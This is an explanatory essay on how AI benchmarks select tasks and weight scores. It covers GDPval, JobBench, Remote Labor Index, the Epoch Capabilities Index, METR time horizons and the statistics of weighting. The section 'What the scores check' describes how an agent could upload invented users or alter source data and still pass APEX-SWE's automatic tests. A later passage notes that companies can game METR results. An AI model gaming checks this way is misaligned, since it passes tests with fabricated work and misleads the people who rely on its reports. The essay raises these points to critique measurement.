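Some recent benchmarks have explicit rules for which tasks to include, based on economic value, what workers want to hand over, or what clients pay for.

#### Economic value

OpenAI designed GDPval to test economically valuable work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. A language model was used to classify duties as digital or not, and duties with higher O\*NET ratings for relevance, importance or frequency counted for more.

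The rule selected 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each, based on real examples of their work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert 47.6% of the time.

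GDPval is broad for its size. Its 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of Wang and colleagues' job classification, while the 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a test of online shopping, cover 8.7%. But GDPval's selection rule leaves out large areas of work. Its nine sectors don't include farming, construction or transport. It covers registered nurses but not home care aides, presumably because most of an aide's work is physical. Even the nursing tasks include only what a nurse could do alone at a computer, since Patwardhan and colleagues exclude manual work and anything that requires communication between people.

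The rule also gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children or parents, because GDP leaves it out. GDP does include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes, which helps make real estate the largest of the nine sectors, at 13.8%.

High total pay gets an occupation onto the list but doesn't affect how much it counts in the test. General and operations managers together earn about $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet each occupation supplies 30 tasks. If tasks were weighted by total pay, the managers would count about 265 times as much. Using equal numbers of tasks makes the test broader and may well be the better choice, but it is a second judgment that doesn't follow from the principle of economic value.

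#### Workers' wishes

Li and colleagues object that benchmarks like GDPval measure which work AI could take over, but not which work people would like to give up. They built JobBench from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do them. JobBench includes only duties that scored above 3, are digital, and can be graded.

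This can change which part of a job a test covers. Reporters particularly wanted help checking facts against reference materials. In one GDPval task, the system turns a prepared packet of sources into an article. In a JobBench task, the system has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where the water exceeded safe limits, and identify the communities most at risk.

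Pay still strongly affects the selection. Li and colleagues took the occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages. A well-paid occupation with an average of 3.1 could therefore rank above a poorly paid one with an average of 4.5, even though its workers are much less interested in handing over their duties.

Li and colleagues also say that their approach favours helping workers over replacing them. The survey supports only part of this claim. Workers can say which duties they would like to lose, but employers usually decide what happens next. If AI takes over the most tedious third of a job, the employer might give people more interesting work or employ fewer of them. Clients and patients may also have different wishes from workers. A doctor might be glad to hand over explaining test results, while patients would rather hear them from the doctor.

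The best agent scored 45.9% on JobBench when scores on GDPval had already passed 70. This gap doesn't show that AI is worse at the work people want to hand over, because JobBench also has messier source files, sometimes with conflicting information, and its graders give no credit for a chain of reasoning unless every step is right. A fair comparison would apply the same marking to duties workers want to hand over and duties they want to keep.

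#### What clients pay for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 finished freelance projects, mostly collected through the online marketplace Upwork. They include animation, architecture, product design, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with, the finished work and usually a price. The median price was $200 and the average was $633. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

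When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did this for 2.5% of the projects. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

These percentages measure how much AI can do of only some kinds of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, contact with the client or a team. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. Excluding writing is sensible if the aim is to track progress on difficult work, but it lowers the score. If writing had made up a fifth of the index and Fable 5 had completed 90% of the writing projects, its score would have been about 31%, almost twice its actual score.

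The index's ranking of models can change with how projects are weighted. Its main score counts every project equally, while a second measure adds up the prices of the completed projects. In the first round of tests, Grok 4 led on the main score, completing 2.1% of the projects to GPT-5's 1.7%, but GPT-5 led on the second measure, with $1,180 to Grok 4's $858. The completion rates differ by about one project, so these results are weak evidence of which model was better. But even people who agree that the market should set the weights have to choose whether to count each sale equally or by its price.

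Measuring results in dollars gives a few clients a lot of influence. The most expensive project cost $22,500, about 112 times the median and nearly 16% of the total value of the index. A price reflects how much money the client has as well as how useful the work is. Some of the prices are freelancers' estimates of a fair fee, so they may not match what anyone paid.

### Paperwork for an elderly parent

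Under the three rules, the weight given to organising an elderly man's care depends heavily on who does it. The work involves filling in insurance forms, checking bills against appointments and phoning clinics about missing referrals. His daughter might do it unpaid, or a medical secretary or freelance assistant might do it.

| Who does the paperwork | Economic value (GDPval) | Workers' wishes (JobBench) | What clients pay for (Remote Labor Index) |
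|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | None, because she earns no wage for it | None, because the survey asks people about their occupations | None, because nobody buys it |
| Medical secretary | Some for the forms and bills, none for the phone calls | Depends on how much secretaries want to hand it over and on their total pay | None, because it is part of a long-term job |
| Freelance assistant | Depends on the total pay of the occupation | Depends on the occupation's ratings and total pay | Possibly some for the forms, none for the phone calls |

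Medical secretaries are one of GDPval's 44 occupations, so 5 of the 220 public tasks, or about 2.3%, represent their work. Those five tasks would have to cover the forms and bills along with everything else medical secretaries do.

JobBench's rule should give tedious paperwork a lot of weight, because people tend to want to be rid of it. It would give less weight to duties workers enjoy, such as talking to the old man about his day, however much those duties matter to him. On Upwork, a family could look for help under "virtual assistance", but none of the index's 240 projects came from that category. A $50 project from it would have counted as much as any other project in the main score and a quarter as much as the median project in the dollar score.

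Other rules would give the daughter's work a lot of weight. A test-maker could weight each task by the hours people spend on it, paid or not, or by the harm that results when it goes wrong. Someone who wants to forecast AI's effect on wages has good reason to use GDPval's rule instead, but a test of general capability has no single purpose to settle which rule to use.

### What the scores check

Including a task in a benchmark gives it some weight, but the score may depend only on the parts that are easiest to check. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the programming benchmark APEX-SWE in which the agent writes a script to upload a list of users to online storage. Six automatic tests check things like whether the script runs and whether a non-empty file arrives in the right place. None compares the file with the original list, so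 an agent could upload invented users and pass.

Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them an agent could change the source data and still pass every test. A company would probably care more about the accuracy of its user records than about the name of the file, but accuracy doesn't count toward the score in these tasks. Convenience shapes the marking here, as it does the choice of tasks. Expert graders can catch more of these errors than automatic tests can, but they take over an hour on average to make a single comparison in GDPval.

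Many benchmark makers offer no evidence that their scores measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence of construct validity. That figure counts makers who offered a justification, and some justifications may be weak. Most makers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of makers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

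Reusing an exam can subtly distort a result. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that people can handle by hand, so a language model's score wouldn't measure how well it handles larger numbers.

The review covers conference papers published up to 2024, so it doesn't include GDPval, JobBench or the Remote Labor Index, which are much closer to real work than most of the benchmarks it covers. But in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and largely self-contained. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but say that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. In the parent's case, an agent might fill in every form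 perfectly and never notice that the clinic had lost the referral.

### Whose world the data comes from

A benchmark can also favour some countries and cultures without anyone choosing to. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that about 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. If the test photographs followed the same pattern, a system that failed on every photograph from China and India would lose only 2.2 percentage points.

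ImageNet had used image searches in several languages, including Chinese and Spanish, to try to avoid this. Later researchers found that searching in Hindi would have produced a very different collection, even for everyday words such as "spice". A system that recognised only American weddings could therefore do well on a general test of recognising weddings.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report a similar problem in tests of factual knowledge. A study that Kraft co-wrote found that several of 20 question-answering datasets had too many questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular datasets. Branford and Kraft argue that such skews are part of a wider injustice. Developers who top the rankings gain prestige, trust and influence over what others study, and because competing is expensive, these rewards go mainly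 to rich companies. Smaller laboratories and marginalised groups of researchers and users lose out.

They borrow from the philosopher Iris Marion Young the idea that a system can be unjust even if nobody in it means any harm. The idea fits benchmarks well. A researcher who reports an ImageNet score because everyone else does is acting reasonably, but when thousands of researchers do the same, American photographs continue to count for more than Indian ones. Some conflicts of interest are more direct. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used its results on the benchmark to advertise a new model. Neither organization disclosed the arrangement until the model came out.

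The evidence for skewed data is stronger than the evidence for injustice. To establish injustice, one would also have to show who is worse off as a result and that they have a fair claim to something better. Branford and Kraft also go too far when they say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders from taking part. The Remote Labor Index leaves out much work, but an animator who sells projects online has good reason to care that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months.

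## How do averages and statistical models set the weights?

Once a benchmark maker has chosen the tasks, someone still has to combine the results into a score. Every method for doing this sets weights, often without anyone deliberately choosing them.

### Counting questions or counting subjects

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers 57 subjects. Its test set has 14,042 questions, with 1,534 on professional law but only 100 on each of several other subjects, including abstract algebra. If every question counts equally, professional law makes up 10.9% of the score and abstract algebra 0.7%, so law counts about 15 times as much. Weighting the subjects equally instead gives each about 1.75%.

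The choice between counting questions equally and counting subjects equally can change which AI model scores higher. Suppose model A scores ten points higher than model B in professional law, which has about 1,530 questions. B scores ten points higher in each of five subjects with 100 questions each: abstract algebra, college chemistry, college mathematics, computer security and medical genetics. The two tie on everything else. A then answers about 153 more law questions correctly, while B answers 50 more across its five subjects. A leads by 0.74 points when questions count equally, but B leads by 0.70 points when subjects count equally.

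Averaging by subject isn't neutral either, because MMLU divides mathematics into several subjects, from elementary school to college, and each gets its own share.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a compromise for its own tasks. It sorts them into families of similar tasks and gives each family a total weight proportional to the square root of its size, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). Under that rule, professional law would count about 3.9 times as much as abstract algebra. This makes some sense, because the hundredth question on a subject adds less information than the first. But nothing in the exam makes the square root correct, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice of weights as essentially a choice of which problems to average over.

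### Putting different tests on one scale

When tests have different scales or difficulties, people often convert the results before adding them. Each conversion determines how much a point on one task counts relative to a point on another. Suppose model A scores 80 in bookkeeping and 30 in contract review, while model B scores 60 and 45. Model A has the higher average, 55 to 52.5.

One common conversion expresses each result as a percentage of a human score, so 100 means human level. Another stretches each test's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. The table uses assumed human scores of 80 in bookkeeping and 50 in contract review. The stretched scores are calculated with one extra model, either C, which scores 20 and 40, or D, which scores 70 and 0.

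| Method | A | B | Value of one contract-review point, in bookkeeping points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55 | 52.5 | 1 |
| Divide by the human score | 80 | 82.5 | 1.6 |
| Stretch to 0–100, with C as third model | 50 | 83.3 | 4 |
| Stretch to 0–100, with D as third model | 83.3 | 50 | 0.44 |

Dividing by the human score puts B ahead, because people find contract review harder and each point there therefore counts for more. The result also depends on which people take the test. If novices scored only 25 in contract review, a point there would be worth 3.2 bookkeeping points.

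With stretched scores, the order of A and B depends on which third model is included. C is bad at bookkeeping, so including it widens the range of scores on that test and makes A's lead over B look small. Including D, which is bad at contract review, has the same effect on B's lead there.

Counting wins against other models has a similar problem. Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five, so A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. A new model then loses to both on the three tests that A won and finishes between them on the other two. A has now won six of its ten comparisons and B has won seven, so B moves ahead although neither model's scores have changed. Win rates also ignore margins, so a one-point win counts as much as a forty-point win.

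Artificial Analysis mostly avoids this dependence on rivals by using fixed conversions and stated weights, except in the test that produces Elo ratings. In its Intelligence Index, for example, the scientific computing test counts for 15% of the total and the test of difficult questions for 10%.

A test's effect on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its stated weight. If the leading models score between 70 and 80 on a test weighted at 15%, it can separate their overall scores by at most 1.5 points. A test weighted at only 10% can separate them by up to 4 points if their scores on it range from 20 to 60.

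### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model in place of chosen weights. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks with item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Each benchmark counts as a single item. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the formula:

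$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

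On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. If two models get those scores, the formula puts them three units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

Epoch AI uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that were given different tests, as long as enough other results connect them. The units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and scores about 150 on the current one.

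The formula has no term for how important a benchmark is, but some benchmarks still affect a model's score more than others. Suppose a model scores 50% on benchmark X and 73% on benchmark Y, and both have a difficulty of 0. If Y has a slope of 1, X alone implies a capability of 0 and Y alone implies a capability of 1. Keeping the difficulties and slopes fixed, the capability with the smallest total squared error is:

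| Benchmarks in the calculation | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| X and Y, both with a slope of 1 | 0.47 |
| X with a slope of 2, Y with a slope of 1 | 0.19 |
| X with a slope of 2, four benchmarks like Y with a slope of 1 | 0.54 |

When benchmark X is steeper, the estimate moves towards the value X implies. On a steep benchmark, a small difference in capability should produce a large difference in score, so the calculation gives the score more weight. Adding more benchmarks like Y moves the estimate back towards the value Y implies, even if they all test much the same thing.

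A benchmark's influence also depends on the model's score. A small change in a score $p$ moves the estimate roughly in proportion to $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$. A point gained at 50% has about five times the effect of a point gained at 95%, so a benchmark loses influence as models master it.

These properties are reasonable for a method that estimates what benchmarks have in common, but they are a poor guide to importance. For example, a test of care coordination might have a shallow slope because patients' cases vary so much. It would then have little influence on the index, no matter how many patients depend on that work.

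According to Lewis, the index currently covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Benchmark makers have recently concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Epoch AI's mathematics subset has four entries, two of which are tiers of FrontierMath. Lewis also calculated that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes averaging about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The subjects that benchmark makers currently favour can therefore gain influence both by having more benchmarks and by having benchmarks with steeper slopes.

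Someone also has to decide how to score models that lack an ability. Lewis understands that Epoch AI leaves out vision benchmarks when it scores models that can't process images. That is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning, but a buyer who needs to read scanned forms would want those models to score zero on the vision benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that a single index works because benchmark scores are highly correlated, but it leaves open what their shared dimension means.

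### METR's time horizon

METR expresses ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, partly because models were mastering individual benchmarks so quickly that it was hard to compare weak models with strong ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

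METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks in its 2026 suite and used experts' values for those. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

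$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.7, the curve gives it a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes. Whoever picks the success rate is judging how bad failures are, and the choice affects how much progress people see. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, but by Lewis's figures its 80% horizon was only about 1.4 times as long.

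The human times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time they take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

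#### Why hours don't settle the weights

Hours provide a common unit for very different kinds of work. Repairing a program and calming an angry customer can both take an hour, but METR's suite covers only the first kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier and involve other people.

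Changing the tasks in the suite changes the measured time horizons, even within software. METR (2026) expanded the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This increased the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to the older model's from 16 to 59. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

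The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, and random variation and new testing software caused some of the changes. Still, METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. ErnestScribbler's checks varied the treatment of human times, so they don't show that the doubling time would hold for a different choice of tasks.

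A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the older suite fell within an important range of lengths, and that most of them involved cybersecurity or machine learning. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A company could therefore raise its result by training on similar tasks, which companies already have commercial reasons to do.

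By early 2026 the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

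The same update included tasks that require judgment, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Anyone who wants a single number for general ability must decide how much these weaker results should count against a working week of software engineering.

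#### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, though many of these had less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Combining such different horizons again requires a choice of weights. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours in software and ten minutes in operating a computer. The ordinary average is about five hours. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, is 77 minutes with equal weights and about 4.4 hours with 80% of the weight on software. Measuring performance in units of time doesn't settle which of these figures to use.

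The method may not apply to some work, because a time horizon is a poor measure of a model's ability if long tasks are hardly harder for it than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes humans and AI success in tests of video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

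Time horizons may be much shorter on real work, even in AI research, a field close to METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they rely on converting ECI scores to horizons, but small differences in method are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

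### Whether the steps are equal

People use these scores to say that a new model was a big leap or that progress is speeding up. Such claims require an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has this property.

Suppose a benchmark scores models by the share of its 300 problems they solve, and a single trick solves 60 of them. A model that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points, while a model that improves in ways the problems don't test gains nothing. The choice of problems therefore determines how much each kind of improvement raises the score.

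In the ECI, how much a gain in score counts depends on the curve $\sigma$. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's researchers also tried a straight line with flat ends, which fitted the data about equally well. With the straight line, the second gain counts only about 1.65 times as much as the first. He considers this a minor problem because changing the curve leaves the broad trend much the same.

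Lewis worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, because benchmark makers keep designing new tests around the latest models. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Benchmark makers were then releasing many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, whose curves were steeper than those of earlier tests. Some of the apparent acceleration might therefore come from the change in tests. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

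Lewis objects to treating time horizons as an exception to the criticism of benchmark scales, as some critics do because time is a natural unit. By his figures, the 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to time, that 426-minute gain is more than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings of the horizon, the same gain is only about 1.3 doublings.

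Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks with a curve that could bend to fit the data. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their approach also did better than the standard one, on all 12 of their measures, at predicting results on tasks outside the fitted data.

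A stricter statistical model, which gives every benchmark the same slope, can produce steps that are equal in one sense. If every slope were 1, gaining one unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every benchmark. If some benchmarks had a slope of 2, the same gain would multiply the odds on those by about 7.4, so a unit would no longer have a single meaning. Lewis accepts that researchers might assemble benchmarks with equal slopes. He replies that they would then have a proper scale for the ability to answer test questions, which may not be proportional to ability at the work those questions represent.

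#### Replies to Lewis

One commenter on Lewis's essay replies that temperature wasn't simple to measure either. Different thermometers disagree between their calibration points. Scientists and engineers deal with this by building models to predict outcomes they care about and checking whether the models work. Epoch AI similarly suggests that a point on the ECI might one day correspond to a certain amount of revenue.

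This is a good answer for anyone with a specific outcome in mind, and Lewis himself thinks economic measures are the least bad option. But a scale that fits revenue may not fit patients' health or the risk of a cyberattack.

Another reply is that progress on several independent measures, including time horizons, sped up at around the same time as progress on the ECI. However, Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and computers can easily check. Their agreement is good evidence that models improved faster at that kind of work, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

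A third commenter points out that steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same progress in different units, and Lewis agrees. This resolves the apparent conflict between the two measures, but it doesn't show which one is proportional to capability.

Lewis's argument largely doesn't affect rankings, because he accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the test measures, and that people can sometimes tell that one gap is larger than another. It is a bigger problem for weighted averages, because a fixed weight treats every point on a task as equally valuable. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it almost never fails, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded. A weighted average would give more than 20 times as much credit for raising the autopilot's success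 rate from 40% to 60% as for raising it from 99% to 99.9%, even though the autopilot would still be too unreliable to use at 60%.

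## Do the weights matter if all scores rise together?

These choices might make little difference in practice. In the three-task example, the weights could decide the order only because each system beat the other on at least one task. If models that do well on one task usually do well on the rest, almost any sensible weights will produce a similar ranking. Statisticians established this long ago, and it is mostly true of AI benchmarks too, as long as the models being compared differ widely in ability.

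### Why reweighting changes so little

A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means that they move together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, found that under common conditions, almost any two weighted totals of the same correlated variables are highly correlated. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies this to decisions such as hiring from the top of a ranked list, and concludes that the order stays almost the same whatever the weights. Howard Wainer, building on work by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, argued in 1976 that equal weights usually predict an outcome nearly as well as the statistically best ones.

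The reason is that every total contains whatever the tests have in common, however someone weights them. The weights affect only what is particular to each test, and much of that averages out. Suppose every test has the same spread of scores and every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. If $u_i$ and $w_i$ are two sets of weights, each adding up to 1, the correlation between the two totals is

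$$\rho = \frac{r + (1-r)\sum u_i w_i}{\sqrt{\left(r + (1-r)\sum u_i^2\right)\left(r + (1-r)\sum w_i^2\right)}}$$

Suppose two buyers have strongly opposed priorities. One gives six of twelve tests three times as much weight as the other six, and the second does the reverse. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/24, so $\sum u_i w_i$ is 0.0625 and the sum of squares is about 0.104 for each buyer. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks on a real leaderboard. With $r = 0.79$, the correlation between the buyers' totals is 0.803/0.812, or 0.989. The table gives results for other cases.

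| Correlation between tests | 4 tests | 12 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| 0.79 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

If the totals follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.989 means that the buyers disagree about which model is better in roughly one pair in 21. With uncorrelated tests, they would disagree about three pairs in ten. Two buyers who each used a different six of the twelve tests would still disagree about only one pair in 11. This is a serious challenge to anyone who worries about the task mix, because disagreement stays low when buyers leave tasks out as well as when they reweight them.

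Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, accepted the general trend but thought Wainer had oversold it. He showed that the assumptions in Wainer's proof could hold only with three tests or fewer. He also worked out when the trend fails. If the tests fall into clusters, someone can choose weights that favour one cluster over another, and the differences no longer average out. For sensibly scaled tests, the lowest correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one is given approximately by

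$$\rho^2_{\min} \approx \frac{1}{1 + v^2\,\lambda_2/\lambda_1}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and it equals 0.5 for each of the buyers. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the amounts of variation along the two strongest dimensions in the scores. On Zhu's leaderboard these are 9.53 and 0.91, so even the least favourable weights with $v = 0.5$ give a correlation of 0.988 with the plain average. If the second dimension were half as strong as the first, that correlation would be 0.943, and the weighted total and the plain average would order about one pair in nine differently.

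Rozeboom advised that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". Arguing over whether coding should make up 25% or 27% of an index is pointless, but whether larger changes matter depends on how much a single dimension dominates the scores.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such dimensions in the 39 benchmarks that then made up Epoch's capabilities index. This method first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds the sum that accounts for the most variation while being independent of the first, and so on.

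The first dimension accounted for about half of the variation. The benchmarks that weighed substantially in it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scores high on this dimension tends to do well on everything. The dimension is the AI counterpart of the general factor in human intelligence tests. Most of the remaining dimensions were no larger than those in random data.

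The second dimension was a borderline case. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, but comparatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

The calculation makes "Claudiness" independent of general capability, so a low score on it doesn't mean that a model is worse. But changing the weights can predictably favor one developer. Moving weight from vision and mathematics to agentic tasks helps Anthropic's models against OpenAI models of similar general ability, and the effect doesn't average out across Anthropic's models.

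Epoch AI filled the many gaps in the data with estimates based on the five most similar models. This may make the scores look more consistent than they are, since such estimates can't show a model's unusual weaknesses.

### One leaderboard, two answers

Zhu took the data from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on July 6, 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as a particular amount of reasoning effort. Zhu used only the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, so there were no missing scores to fill in. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and a test of banking workflows, were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. The other eight covered subjects such as science, coding and following instructions.

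Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses, and tried to find out in two ways.

The structural test checked whether some benchmarks vary together for reasons other than general ability. A standard rule keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in nearly all random datasets of the same size. The first factor easily passed, with a strength of 9.53 against a cutoff of 1.79. The second failed, at 0.91 against 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore didn't form a separate factor, and they still didn't after Zhu adjusted all the scores for the models' release dates. They did separate when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but the rule didn't justify that many.

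The predictive test estimated each benchmark's scores from those of the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, which cut the average squared error by about a sixth. This improvement was small but statistically reliable, and it was similar for the eight other benchmarks. It appeared only with linear prediction methods, but with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately, the simple average did better than the three factors.

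The economic benchmarks failed the structural test but passed the predictive one. Zhu explains that with only 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be strong to be distinguished from chance, while a small improvement in prediction can still show up consistently. Both results fit a leaderboard with one dominant dimension and some weaker structure that a single score loses. The predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks contribute something unique, because the other three were still available when Zhu predicted the fourth.

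The number of dimensions also depends on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. But studies repeatedly find a first factor much larger than the rest. Another study found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

Zhu's most useful finding for anyone choosing a model may be that release dates account for about half of the variation in the first factor. Scores rise together partly because a model from this summer beats one from last year at nearly everything. Adjusting for release dates lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

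### Why the scores rise together

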